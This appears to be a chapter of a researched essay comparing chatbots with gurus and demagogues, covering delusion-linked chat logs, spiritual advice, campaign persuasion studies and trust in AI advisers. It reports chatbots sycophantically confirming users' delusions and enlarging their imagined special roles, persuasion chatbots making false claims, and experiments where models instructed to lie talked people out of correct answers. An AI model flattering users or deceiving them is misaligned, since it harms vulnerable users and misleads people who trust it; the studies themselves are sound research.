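Mental illness can begin before a person starts using a chatbot. People have long built delusions around the technology of their time, and in 1919 the psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, talk for hours and feel on the verge of a great discovery, with or without a chatbot. Brooks had no history of mental illness, but a psychiatrist who read parts of his transcript for the newspaper saw signs of a manic episode.

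Moore and colleagues can't separate these possibilities. They had no diagnoses, and they had no comparison group for their 19 users because they left out logs without signs of delusion. Even the high rate of sycophancy may not set these users apart, since Frantzi and colleagues, using a different definition, found that nearly all ordinary conversations with an uninstructed GPT-4o were sycophantic. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes Moore as saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

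That cautious wording seems right. In the logs, chatbots confirmed delusions, which a sensible friend would not have done, and it would be surprising if thousands of confirmations made no difference. But nobody can tell from the logs how many of these people would have become ill anyway, or how many vulnerable people a chatbot has calmed down. It would help to know whether hospitals see more or fewer first episodes of psychosis after a company changes how readily its chatbot agrees.

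### Spiritual advice at any hour

Many people consult chatbots about spiritual matters without any sign of delusion. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) describes a family in Chennai, India, whose 27-year-old relative had died in a car crash. They managed to see a well-known guru, who told the young woman's mother that her daughter's death was the work of karma and a chance to connect with her own inner nature. The family found ChatGPT's responses kinder. They have since found a human guru they like, but his time is limited, unlike the chatbot's.

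Some gurus now offer their own chatbots. The Indian teacher Jaggi Vasudev, known as Sadhguru, has an app that answers questions using a database of his teachings, and "Digital Deepak" draws on decades of talks and books by the self-help author Deepak Chopra. This is routinization in Weber's sense, because pupils get answers in the teacher's name without the teacher present. It also lets a guru give private attention to far more pupils than he could meet.

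On GitaGPT, avatars of the god Krishna offer advice based on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. Its founder, Vikas Sahu, trusts it because he regards the text as the word of God. "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" he asked. But the program writes new sentences, so its advice about a divorce, for example, can be wrong even if the scripture is right. Liz Bucar, a professor of religion, also objects that a sacred text needs a community to interpret it.

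General chatbots don't seem to recruit for any faith. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that the user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. They tried every pairing of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, and another model scored each reply from discouraging to encouraging. No model urged anyone to convert. On average, though, the replies were more encouraging about joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths than about leaving them, and less encouraging about becoming an atheist, an agnostic or a Jehovah's Witness.

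Anthropic's models slightly discouraged changes on average, while most of the others encouraged whatever change the user proposed. Unlike a missionary, such a chatbot would have encouraged many of the same people to make the opposite change if they had proposed it.

### Who leads when the user supplies the role

A chatbot can take a user through much the same stages as a guru's circle, but someone else often does the work.

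| Stage | In a guru's circle | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Members look for recruits | The user starts, often with a practical question |
| Attention | Members give up their own time | The program answers at any hour |
| Commitment | The group asks for a little more each time | The user chooses to stay longer |
| Special role | The teacher or members confer it | The user hints at it and the chatbot enlarges on it |
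| Doubters | Members discourage contact with them | Nobody forbids contact, but long chats leave less time for it |
| Failure | Members explain it together | The user asks and the chatbot supplies a reason |

Unlike a guru, a chatbot usually has no plan to turn a listener into a follower. Moon wanted full-time members, and his followers knew what they were inviting a guest to join. A chatbot company may want a subscription, but it has no reason to want a customer to found a church or write to the security services. A chatbot doesn't normally demand obedience either, so users who call it "Master" are mostly submitting on their own initiative.

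Chatbot users usually have no congregation either, so no fellow believers teach them to revere the chatbot, as Barker's recruits learned to revere Moon, or make it painful to leave. But they may also hear no doubts except their own, whereas members of Martin's group could hear one another's, and several left before the last deadline. Spiralism partly provides a congregation, because its users teach one another what an awakened chatbot sounds like.

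The nearest human parallel to a chatbot in this role may be Riecken rather than Martin. He arrived with no message, but the group decided he was an emissary and asked him for guidance. He accepted that status, and when he announced that he no longer had doubts, he helped revive the group's fading belief. He had his own purpose, which a chatbot may not have, but it wasn't the one his followers imagined.

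In conversations like these, the user proposes the role and the story, then becomes a follower by believing the answers. The chatbot also adds details, arguments and praise that the user might never have thought of. In separate work, Moore and colleagues are trying to measure whether the user or the chatbot more often pushes a delusion forward.

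## Demagogues, broadcasting and mass audiences

A demagogue has to win over several thousand people with an evening's speech, or several million with half an hour on the radio, whereas a guru may spend years on one follower. Psychologists have listed the rhetorical devices that demagogues use, and economists and political scientists have tried to measure how many votes such speeches win.

### Nine tactics in one speech

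John Antonakis, who studies leadership at the University of Lausanne, has identified nine verbal tactics that make a speaker seem charismatic. *Just Words?* (Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tactics and tests their effect on listeners. In the invented passage below, a candidate in a fishing port where the cannery has closed uses all nine.

> They have picked this harbour clean, like gulls on a fish crate. And who got fat on it? When my father came off the boats, one wage fed six of us, and he never begged an office for permission to work. You're tired of being laughed at. They count their money while we count our empty moorings. It's wrong, and everyone in this hall knows it. By next summer I want every boat back on that water. We have the hands, the nerve and the numbers, and nobody is going to stop us.

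The gulls are a metaphor, which gives listeners a picture to remember. The rhetorical question gets them looking for a culprit, and the story about the father has a moral. The candidate puts the crowd's feeling into words by telling them they are tired of being laughed at. A contrast then sets the town against its enemies. The candidate next expresses moral conviction, sets an ambitious goal, and finishes with a three-part list and a promise of success. Antonakis and his colleagues add three nonverbal tactics: gestures, facial expressions and a lively voice.

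The candidate never says who "they" are or how the boats will come back. Listeners fill these gaps themselves, much as Hyman's clients did. The unnamed enemy and the missing plan make this passage demagogic. But the nine tactics aren't dishonest in themselves, and someone raising money for a lifeboat could use them all. Charisma in this sense is much narrower than Weber's, because it is a style that people can learn, and listeners can enjoy it without believing the speaker has a special gift.

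### A charismatic speech about envelopes

In November 2013, Birmingham Children's Hospital needed about 30,000 fundraising letters put into envelopes. Antonakis and his colleagues hired temporary workers to do this at home, without telling them that the job was also an experiment. The 106 workers who came for instructions, mostly in groups of up to eight, heard a professional actor give a five-minute speech about why the work mattered.

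The actor gave two versions of the speech with much the same content. The plain one used 16 of the verbal tactics in 41 sentences, and the charismatic one used 44 in 48. Everyone received £28.40. One group, which heard the plain speech, also earned 12p for every envelope after the first 220.

| Speech and pay | Average envelopes completed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain speech, fixed pay | 230.9 | |
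| Charismatic speech, fixed pay | 271.2 | +17% |
| Plain speech, fixed pay and bonus | 277.7 | +20% |

The charismatic speech worked about as well as the bonus, and spot checks found no drop in quality. But the estimate is rough. With a p-value of 0.04, the true gain could be anywhere from about two envelopes to nearly eighty. Only five groups heard the charismatic speech, and the p-value rose to 0.056 when the researchers allowed for possible influence among group members. The actor also used far more gestures and facial expressions in the charismatic version, so the words may not explain the whole effect. The workers had already agreed to help a children's hospital, and getting willing people to work harder is easier than converting opponents.

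The researchers then ran three laboratory experiments in which groups of four decided, over ten rounds, how much money to put into a shared pot. Before the first round, participants watched a plain or a charismatic video urging them to contribute. Charisma had an effect of about 19% in the experiment where people watched the video together, and a weaker effect in the two where they watched separately. Other differences between the experiments might explain the gap. But if watching together does strengthen the effect, then some of a demagogue's power over a crowd comes from people listening together.

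### Whether the tactics work for a language model

Typed messages may be a poor medium for charisma. In another study by the same team, students wrote messages urging other students to contribute to a shared pot, and the researchers rewrote some of the messages to use more of the charismatic tactics. This did not change how much students contributed.

Experiments on language models have tested some of these devices, usually under other names. In the British experiments of 2025, telling a model to use stories made it less persuasive than telling it to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues asked the human persuaders in their 2026 experiments what they had relied on. In 71% of conversations, the persuaders named stories, the other person's values, or questions and careful listening ahead of facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those in which facts came first, and the AI still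 outperformed the persuaders in them by 6 points.

A model can write a speech like the candidate's in seconds, and chatbots' everyday prose is already full of contrasts and three-part lists. Neither makes a chatbot charismatic to someone reading alone. A fair test would have a model present the same facts with and without the nine tactics, in text and in speech, to people on their own and in groups.

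### Hitler's campaign appearances

Few speakers have a greater reputation for moving crowds than Adolf Hitler. German authorities evidently believed his speeches had power, since Bavaria and many other states banned him from speaking in public in 1925. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. Over the next six years he made 455 public appearances before a total audience of at least 4.5 million, counting people again each time they came. His party's share of the national vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932.

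To find out how much the speeches contributed, Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, compared places that Hitler visited with similar places that he didn't. A simple comparison would mislead, because his party sent him where it expected to do well. They therefore estimated how likely each place was to get a visit, using such things as the size of its electorate, the strength of the local party and, for 1932, the distance to an airfield. They then matched visited places with unvisited ones that had been about as likely to get a visit, and compared how the Nazi vote had changed:

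effect of a visit = change in visited places − change in similar unvisited places

Suppose that the Nazi vote rose from 18% to 37% in a county Hitler visited and from 17% to 35% in a similar county he didn't. The vote rose 18 points without a visit, so his visit accounts for only one point of the first county's 19-point rise.

Hitler's speeches had a negligible effect in the parliamentary elections. They had more effect in the second round of the presidential election in April 1932, which followed a campaign of about a month. His opponent, the 84-year-old president Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances. Hitler lost, but according to IFLScience, the speeches gained him one or two percentage points where he held rallies.

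Even a gifted speaker might change too few votes to have a clear effect on election results. The average audience was just under 10,000. If 8,000 of them already supported the party and a tenth of the other 2,000 changed their vote, the speech would win 200 votes. In a county of 50,000 voters, that is 0.4 percentage points, which would be hard to detect among the huge swings of those years.

The method also can't detect an effect that Hitler had everywhere. Selb and Munzert left neighbouring areas out of the comparison, since people there might have travelled to hear him, but newspapers carried his name across the country. If he made the party more attractive in visited and unvisited counties alike, subtracting the change in one group from the change in the other would remove that effect. The results are therefore strong evidence that his visits won few votes locally, but much weaker evidence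 about what the party would have been without him.

### What changed when the Nazis controlled the radio

Before 1933 the Nazis had no such access to radio. Selb and Munzert summarise a 2015 study by Maja Adena and her colleagues, who used the way radio signals weaken with distance and terrain to estimate how well each area could receive broadcasts. While political programmes favoured the government, areas with better reception gave the Nazis less support. Soon after the Nazis took power in 1933 and gained control of broadcasting, this relationship reversed.

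The United States had its own radio demagogue in Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan who had tens of millions of listeners in the 1930s. He first supported President Franklin Roosevelt and then turned against him. Tianyi Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, also used differences in radio reception caused by terrain to estimate his influence. Where exposure to Coughlin was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between counties, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was about two percentage points lower. The effect was larger in counties with more Catholics. Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states, and the candidate Coughlin backed received about 2% of the vote.

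These results are compatible with those for Hitler's speeches, because a rally lasts an evening and mostly attracts people who already like the speaker, while a radio station can reach people at home every week, including those who would never go to a rally. Repetition may help for a while. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a study of 2,588 people and messages about climate change, several messages had a longer-lasting effect than one, but only in the short term.

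Whoever controls a medium can also keep opponents off it. When Hitler visited a place in 1930, he competed with many other campaigners, but by March 1933 German radio had stopped carrying his opponents' replies. Coughlin never had that power, and his opponent Roosevelt was a very good broadcaster.

### Grievance and organisation

A demagogue needs a receptive audience. In a Hertie School press release, Selb and Munzert say that Hitler's speaking mattered less than conditions such as mass unemployment, weak institutions and voters' alienation from the established parties. The experiments on lying demagogues also suggested that the audience's circumstances matter, since a liar seemed authentic only to his own side and only when they had a grievance.

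Adena and her colleagues found a similar pattern in the period after the Nazis consolidated power. Antisemitic broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had long been strong, but seem to have led to fewer where it had been weak.

Parties turn agreement into votes through organisation. Selb and Munzert cite an earlier study of Hesse, which found that the Nazi vote grew more between 1930 and 1931 in communities where the party held local events. This is only a correlation, and a party may hold more events where it is already growing. Nazi marches through Hamburg also raised the party's support on average, though voters in some districts turned against it after seeing them. A speech alone can't bring out the hundreds of people a march needs.

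### How little most campaigning does

Hitler's small effects are less surprising when compared with those of ordinary campaigns. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns in the United States visited, telephoned or sent advertising to randomly chosen voters and left others alone. Its best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in a general election was zero.

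They found exceptions. Early contact could change people's minds when the effect was measured immediately, but it wore off before polling day. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the other side worked hard to find persuadable voters. But most voters have a party they usually support and have already heard from both sides by the time a canvasser knocks.

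Speakers have also had to choose between a large audience and personal attention. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay written when GPT-3 was current, argued that a shortage of personal time limits persuasion. Television and leaflets change few minds. Friends and partners probably change more, but no one can befriend a million voters. A chatbot can talk individually with a million people, so its influence might be closer to an opinionated spouse's than to a leaflet's.

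### Chatbots and voters in real elections

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises the best-known test of chatbots on voters, a 2025 experiment by Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

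The conversations moved people about two or three points towards the chatbot's candidate on a 0-to-100 scale. About a third of that shift remained a month later. The chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on the candidate's supporters. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

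Someone who moves three points, from 20 to 23, will still vote as before. Only people near the middle are likely to switch, so a three-point move doesn't mean that 3% of voters changed sides. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The effect was larger in similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. On a proposal in Massachusetts to legalise psychedelic drugs, it was more than ten points, perhaps because few people had a settled view.

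Of the 27 techniques the researchers looked for, giving factual information was among the best predictors of success. The chatbots also did better when they talked about a candidate's policies than when they talked about personality. This differs from how a demagogue succeeds, since his appeal depends on who he is. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in every country the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims.

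Other experiments suggest that private conversation may not be essential. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which tailored messages and long chats persuaded people no more than one basic argument did. The British experiments of 2025, however, found a conversation more persuasive than a written message. If the gap is small, a campaign could get much of the persuasive effect by sending everyone the same well-written text.

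### Without a crowd

At a rally, each listener can see that thousands of others agree. A chatbot lacks this advantage but may persuade people without it, because they can take in information when they are alone.

Someone could also use AI to make an opinion look more popular than it is. Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that people tend to conform to the views around them and often misjudge how common those views are. Governments have paid people to post praise online to make a policy look popular. AI makes such posts much cheaper to produce, and a reader who thinks everyone in town supports a new dam may start to support it too.

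If a demagogue promises farmers higher bread prices and townspeople lower ones, a newspaper can print both promises side by side, but a chatbot could make them in private. However, researchers can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times while posing as different voters, which nobody could do with a canvasser.

### Exposure against persuasiveness

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that researchers have concentrated on the wrong number. A message's total effect depends on how many people see it as well as on how far it moves each of them:

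total effect = people exposed × average effect on each

The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones. A dull video that moves 20 million people by 0.1 points has ten times the total effect of a brilliant one that moves 200,000 people by a whole point.

It is difficult to get people to talk to a political chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with campaign videos in two experiments with more than 10,000 people, and found them about equally persuasive. They then bought advertisements on Meta's social networks inviting people to chat. One advertisement, which offered a dollar for chatting, reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 wrote at least two messages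 to the chatbot.

Of the people who saw the invitation, 0.9% had a conversation with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed that a conversation would persuade 5% of those people, roughly the effect that remained about a month after their first experiment. On that assumption, the invitation would persuade about one in 2,300 people who saw it. They assumed that a video advertisement people can't skip would persuade one in 2,000. A conversation with the chatbot was far more persuasive than a viewing of the advertisement, but most people who saw the invitation never started one.

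They also compared costs by dividing the price of reaching someone by the chance of persuading them:

chatbot: $3.68 ÷ 0.05 = about $74 per person persuaded

video: $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per person persuaded

Other ways of recruiting people brought the chatbot's cost down to as little as $48. But the comparison favors the chatbot, because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would work as well in real life as in their experiment, while a video would keep only 1% of its effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed. The median estimate, 14%, would cut the video's cost to about $7. Chen and colleagues also counted changed opinions about college fees for immigrants as "votes", though these may not change how anyone votes.

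In another respect, the comparison understates how persuasive a chatbot can be. The models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, were instructed to emphasize listening and rapport, and they typically wrote under 300 words in a whole conversation. The AI that beat the debaters in 2026 wrote about 300 words in each reply. A more persuasive chatbot would cost less per person persuaded, though someone would still have to find people willing to talk to it.

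People may also object to how a campaign approaches them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to consider an imagined approach from a campaign on an issue they cared about. It came from either a person or a chatbot, with the stated aim of either informing or persuading them. People found the chatbot less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. An open attempt to persuade drew similar disapproval. The chatbot did reliably worse than the person on five of the six measures. The exception was willingness to take part, so this disapproval may damage a campaign's reputation before it reduces its audience.

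### The arithmetic of reach

General-purpose chatbots already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, sometimes about politics. The invented figures below compare an everyday chatbot that ten million voters already use, and that leans slightly towards one side, with a campaign that invites ten million voters to chat.

| | Campaign's chatbot | Everyday chatbot |
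|---|---|---|
| Voters within reach | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share who discuss the election with it | 1% | 30% |
| Share of those whose vote changes | 3% | 0.3% |
| Share of changes that last until polling day | one third | one third |
| Votes changed | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The everyday chatbot is a tenth as persuasive in each conversation but changes three times as many votes. The one-third figure comes from Lin's follow-up after a month, and the 1% is close to what Chen and colleagues found with their paid invitation. The other percentages are guesses. If the lean changed the votes of only one person in 2,000, the everyday chatbot would change 500 votes.

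The effect of persuasion on an election depends as much on which way people are pushed as on how many are persuaded. A demagogue pushes everyone the same way, but a chatbot that agrees with each user pushes people in opposite directions. If conversations change 100,000 votes and all of them go to one candidate, that candidate gains 100,000 votes. If they split 50,500 to 49,500, the net gain is only 1,000. A flattering chatbot could therefore influence many people and hardly change the result.

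Personal harm doesn't cancel out in this way. If 300 million people each have 20 conversations a year about their private lives, and one conversation in a million leads someone to do something they badly regret, that makes 6,000 people a year. Moon's church kept about 4% of the people who volunteered for its workshops as full-time members for two years, so to keep 6,000 it would have needed 150,000 guests and enough members to look after them all.

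The total of 6,000 cases depends on an invented rate of one in a million. The measured rates for Claude count conversations that looked risky, not people who came to harm. Conversations also aren't necessarily independent. If the danger is concentrated in a few people who talk for hours every day, many of the 6,000 cases would happen to the same people. The total includes people who would have done the same thing anyway.

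### Who gains from persuasive AI

In their article on Lin's experiment, Vargiu and Nai asked "who controls this capacity?" Burtell and Woodside expected AI to shift persuasive power towards people with money, data and technical expertise. They added that if governments banned companies from using some kinds of persuasive AI, states and criminals might be the only ones still using it.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways power could become more concentrated. First, rich organisations could buy the best models and replace the professional persuaders they now employ for text-based campaigns. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Second, power could go to the companies that build the models, even if everyone can use the models, because those companies decide which positions a model will argue for.

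They also see how the opposite could happen. A residents' association that can't afford a lobbyist could use a model to keep making its case for a few pounds, and small charities could compete with large ones for donations. Voters might also be better informed, depending on how accurate the model is and what it replaces, since much campaign material is already selective or misleading.

Both effects could happen at once, but they are unlikely to be equal if exposure matters more than persuasiveness. Cheap AI gives the residents' association better arguments but not an audience. A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience, as the German government did when it controlled radio, and even a slight bias in the chatbot's answers would reach all of it. But people can open a rival chatbot in seconds, whereas a German listener in March 1933 had little choice of station. Being able to switch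 would protect people less if one company's model answered most people's questions, or if a government dictated what every model could say.

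## How well listeners can tell a reliable speaker from an unreliable one

Being able to switch to a rival chatbot only helps people who notice that something is wrong with the one they use. Scholars disagree about how good people are at noticing. Some think people check nearly everything they hear, and others think they believe first and check only when something makes them suspicious.

### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

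Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in Paris, argued in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. This contradicts a long tradition of calling ordinary people gullible. Mercier told the podcast 80,000 Hours that writers on the right had done so to justify not letting them vote, and that writers on the left had later done so to explain why the oppressed didn't rebel.

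Mercier argues from evolution that communication lasts only if speakers and listeners both benefit on average, because listeners who kept losing by it would evolve to stop listening. Chimpanzees tend to ignore a person who points to show them where something is, and Mercier thinks this is because they have little reason to trust one another. Humans depend on others for most of what they know. In his view, they could become so open to what others tell them only because they also became good at checking it.

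Listeners first check whether a claim fits what they already believe. A claim that there is an elephant in your garden fails this check at once. Listeners can still accept a claim that fails if it comes with a good argument, or from someone who seems to know the subject and has no reason to mislead them. In experiments with logic puzzles, people readily give up a wrong answer they felt sure of once somebody explains the right one. But a poster or a campaign speech has little room for argument, and its audience usually suspects a motive to mislead. Mercier concludes that mass persuasion works mainly on people who are already inclined to agree.

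The small effects of Hitler's rallies and of modern election campaigns fit this view, as do studies of religious converts. According to Mercier, converts tend to join a group because they like the company and adopt its beliefs later. He also points out that tired or distracted people change their minds less than others. If believing were automatic and only doubt took effort, they should change them more. During the Korean War, captors starved and beat prisoners and made them read Mao for hours, but converted hardly any of them.

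Mercier concedes that people check less carefully when a belief has no practical consequences for them. An employee who has seen the boss shredding documents will probably keep quiet out of fear. Someone who believes the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 is usually happy to say so in public, which would be reckless if the CIA were as ruthless as the theory implies. Mercier calls the employee's belief intuitive and the conspiracy theorist's reflective. Much of what gurus teach is reflective, but some followers do act on it. Charles Laughead, for example, gave up nearly everything because he expected a flood, which never came.

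### Why vigilance can miss a false reputation

Mercier's book builds on earlier work with Dan Sperber, who also wrote about why readers admire obscure gurus. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) used the title phrase for the checks people make on a speaker's competence, honesty and arguments before believing them. They compared this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still keep some watch on where everyone is going.

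Listeners can be vigilant about the source of a claim or about its content, and small children do both. Two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false, and three-year-olds prefer to learn from someone who has been right before.

Vigilance works less well for reputations. If 20 people tell a newcomer that a teacher is wise, but all 20 heard it from the same enthusiast, the newcomer has only one person's opinion. Somebody in a family might notice this, but hardly anybody in a movement of thousands can, so the praise seems like stronger evidence than it is. Sperber and colleagues think gurus' reputations grow this way until followers trust the guru more than anyone whose reliability they have tested for themselves. A follower who then hears the guru say something absurd must doubt either the statement or the guru. Many avoid the choice by assuming the statement is true in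 some sense that the guru understands and they don't.

Groups can also keep criticism out. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes believers who did not welcome dissenters and made it hard for even a neutral writer to attend officially public meetings. It suggests that people in such groups replace their usual vigilance with "epistemic recklessness".

### Believing by default

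Timothy Levine, who studies deception at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, thinks listeners don't usually check whether a speaker is honest. According to his truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest until something prompts them to suspect a lie. The university says that, on this view, people are "perceptually blind to deception".

The idea that people believe others by default is a strong reply to Mercier because it doesn't require people to be stupid. Suppose that 95 out of every 100 statements are honest. Someone who believes them all will be wrong five times. Judging each statement by the speaker's manner would work much worse, because people can hardly tell lies from truths that way. If they get 55% of statements right, they will be wrong 45 times and will insult many honest people. Believing by default is therefore the better policy, but it leaves people open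 to the occasional liar.

Both theories can be partly right. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that writers have exaggerated how gullible people are, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful. A swindler who writes to 100,000 people may make a good living by fooling 100 of them, even if everyone else sees through the letter. Mercier himself admits he once gave twenty euros to a man who falsely claimed to be a doctor who had lost his wallet.

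Laboratory evidence that people automatically believe what they are told is weaker than it first seemed. In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When people were distracted from the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. But as Sperber and colleagues point out, participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When later experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

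Levine's theory is about lies, but if we extend it to honest mistakes, it predicts that people will trust a new adviser straight away and keep trusting until something exposes the errors. Mercier's theory predicts that people will often notice a bad adviser without help, because some of the advice will clash with what they know or rest on poor arguments. Both theories predict that trust will fall once people see that the adviser was wrong.

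### Advisers who were always right, half right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested these predictions in four experiments published in November 2026. Each participant answered 30 questions with two possible answers and said how confident they were in each. Many of the questions were tricky. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when somebody in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and drops it into the pool. (It falls.)

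The participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often people ended that last conversation with the AI's answer.

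| Experiment | Told the right answers? | Last question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | One they had confidently got right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 other students) | No | One they had confidently got right | 38% | not tested | 48% |
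| 4 (140 people recruited online) | Yes | One they were confident about, rightly or wrongly | 90% | 55% | not tested |

When participants saw the right answer after every conversation, they relied much less on an adviser that kept getting things wrong. Without that feedback, they relied on the adviser just as much after four wrong answers in a row. In the third experiment, an adviser that had never been right talked 48% of people out of a correct answer they had felt sure of.

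The always-wrong adviser was more persuasive than the always-right one (48% against 38%), but the difference could be due to chance. With about 50 people in each group, the true difference could be from roughly 30 points in the wrong adviser's favour to 10 points in the right one's. A gap as large as the 46 points seen with feedback is very unlikely.

People also trusted the adviser from the start. In the first experiment, an always-right adviser persuaded 80% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For the half-right adviser, the rate fell from 77% to 54%. A bad record lowered trust more than a good record raised it. Levine's theory would predict this pattern, but Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and let the adviser earn their trust.

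### Too little distrust after four mistakes

Even with feedback, people in the first experiment didn't become suspicious enough. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how they should have reacted when the adviser disagreed with them:

odds that your answer is right = odds before × P(adviser wrong) ÷ P(adviser right)

On the last question, people's average confidence was about 21 on a scale from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (certainty). That corresponds to a 60% chance of being right, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The adviser had been wrong all four times. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record, which gives a cautious estimate that the adviser is right one time in six, or odds of 5 to 1 that the adviser is wrong. Multiplying the two gives odds of 7.5 to 1 that the person's own answer is right, an 88% chance. People should therefore have kept their own answers, but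 61% switched.

The calculation leaves out the adviser's arguments, which may have seemed good. The participants also earned nothing extra for being right. They did notice the mistakes, rating the always-wrong adviser's reliability at only 2.5 on a 7-point scale, but most of them then took its advice anyway. They were no more inclined to think someone had told it to mislead them than to think it had made honest mistakes.

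The people who received no feedback had a harder task than most listeners have in everyday life. They had felt sure of their answers to the first four questions, but two were right and two were wrong. An always-right adviser agreed with their two right answers and an always-wrong adviser with their two wrong ones, so each agreed with them half the time. The questions were also hard enough that 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Somebody who knows a subject well will catch a bad adviser much more often.

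People still showed some vigilance. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, an always-wrong adviser won over 53% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 83% for an always-right one. Some people evidently noticed that the arguments for wrong answers were poor, which Sperber calls vigilance towards the content. But they didn't become more suspicious of the adviser, which would be vigilance towards the source, and by the fifth conversation both advisers were equally persuasive.

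People who enjoyed hard thinking resisted the AI somewhat better. Those who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability got more answers right to begin with but resisted the AI no better.

### Where arguing for the truth helped

A true claim should be easier to defend than a false one, and in experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. These figures combine the first conversations from all four experiments with the last ones from the first, second and fourth. They exclude the last conversations from the third experiment because the AI's final answer there was always false. They also exclude the middle conversations because by then people had begun to judge the adviser by its record.

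Nearly all of this difference came from people who already felt confident. Their statistical model predicts the following success rates for the AI:

| The listener's confidence | Listener was right, AI argued for a falsehood | Listener was wrong, AI argued for the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

People who were unsure moved towards a falsehood about as often as towards the truth. Confidence did much more to help people resist the AI's argument when they were right than when they were wrong, presumably because they had reasons for their answer. This supports Mercier, but people are most likely to consult a chatbot when they don't know the answer.

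True answers were more persuasive than false ones only when people discussed them. In the third experiment, some participants got a single message that stated an answer without reasons. Without feedback, these messages won over 25% of those who disagreed when the answer was true and 32% when it was false. In conversations, the rates were 81% and 48%. Discussion can expose a weak case because the listener can ask questions and the speaker has to stay consistent.

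Some falsehoods were almost impossible to defend. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The right answer is day nine, and models that had to argue for day five admitted they were wrong in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, models abandoned a false position in 8% of conversations and a true one only once in 1,467. All of these cases involved GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. GPT-5, which played the AI adviser in the fourth experiment, never gave in, but the researchers had removed the sourdough question by then.

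### Advice from a person and from a machine

The fourth experiment also had human advisers, who were other participants with the same instructions. People ended up with the AI's answer in 83% of conversations and the human adviser's in 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start, and they measure how often people went along with the advice, not how much they said they trusted it. When the person and the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the human advisers persuaded 50%.

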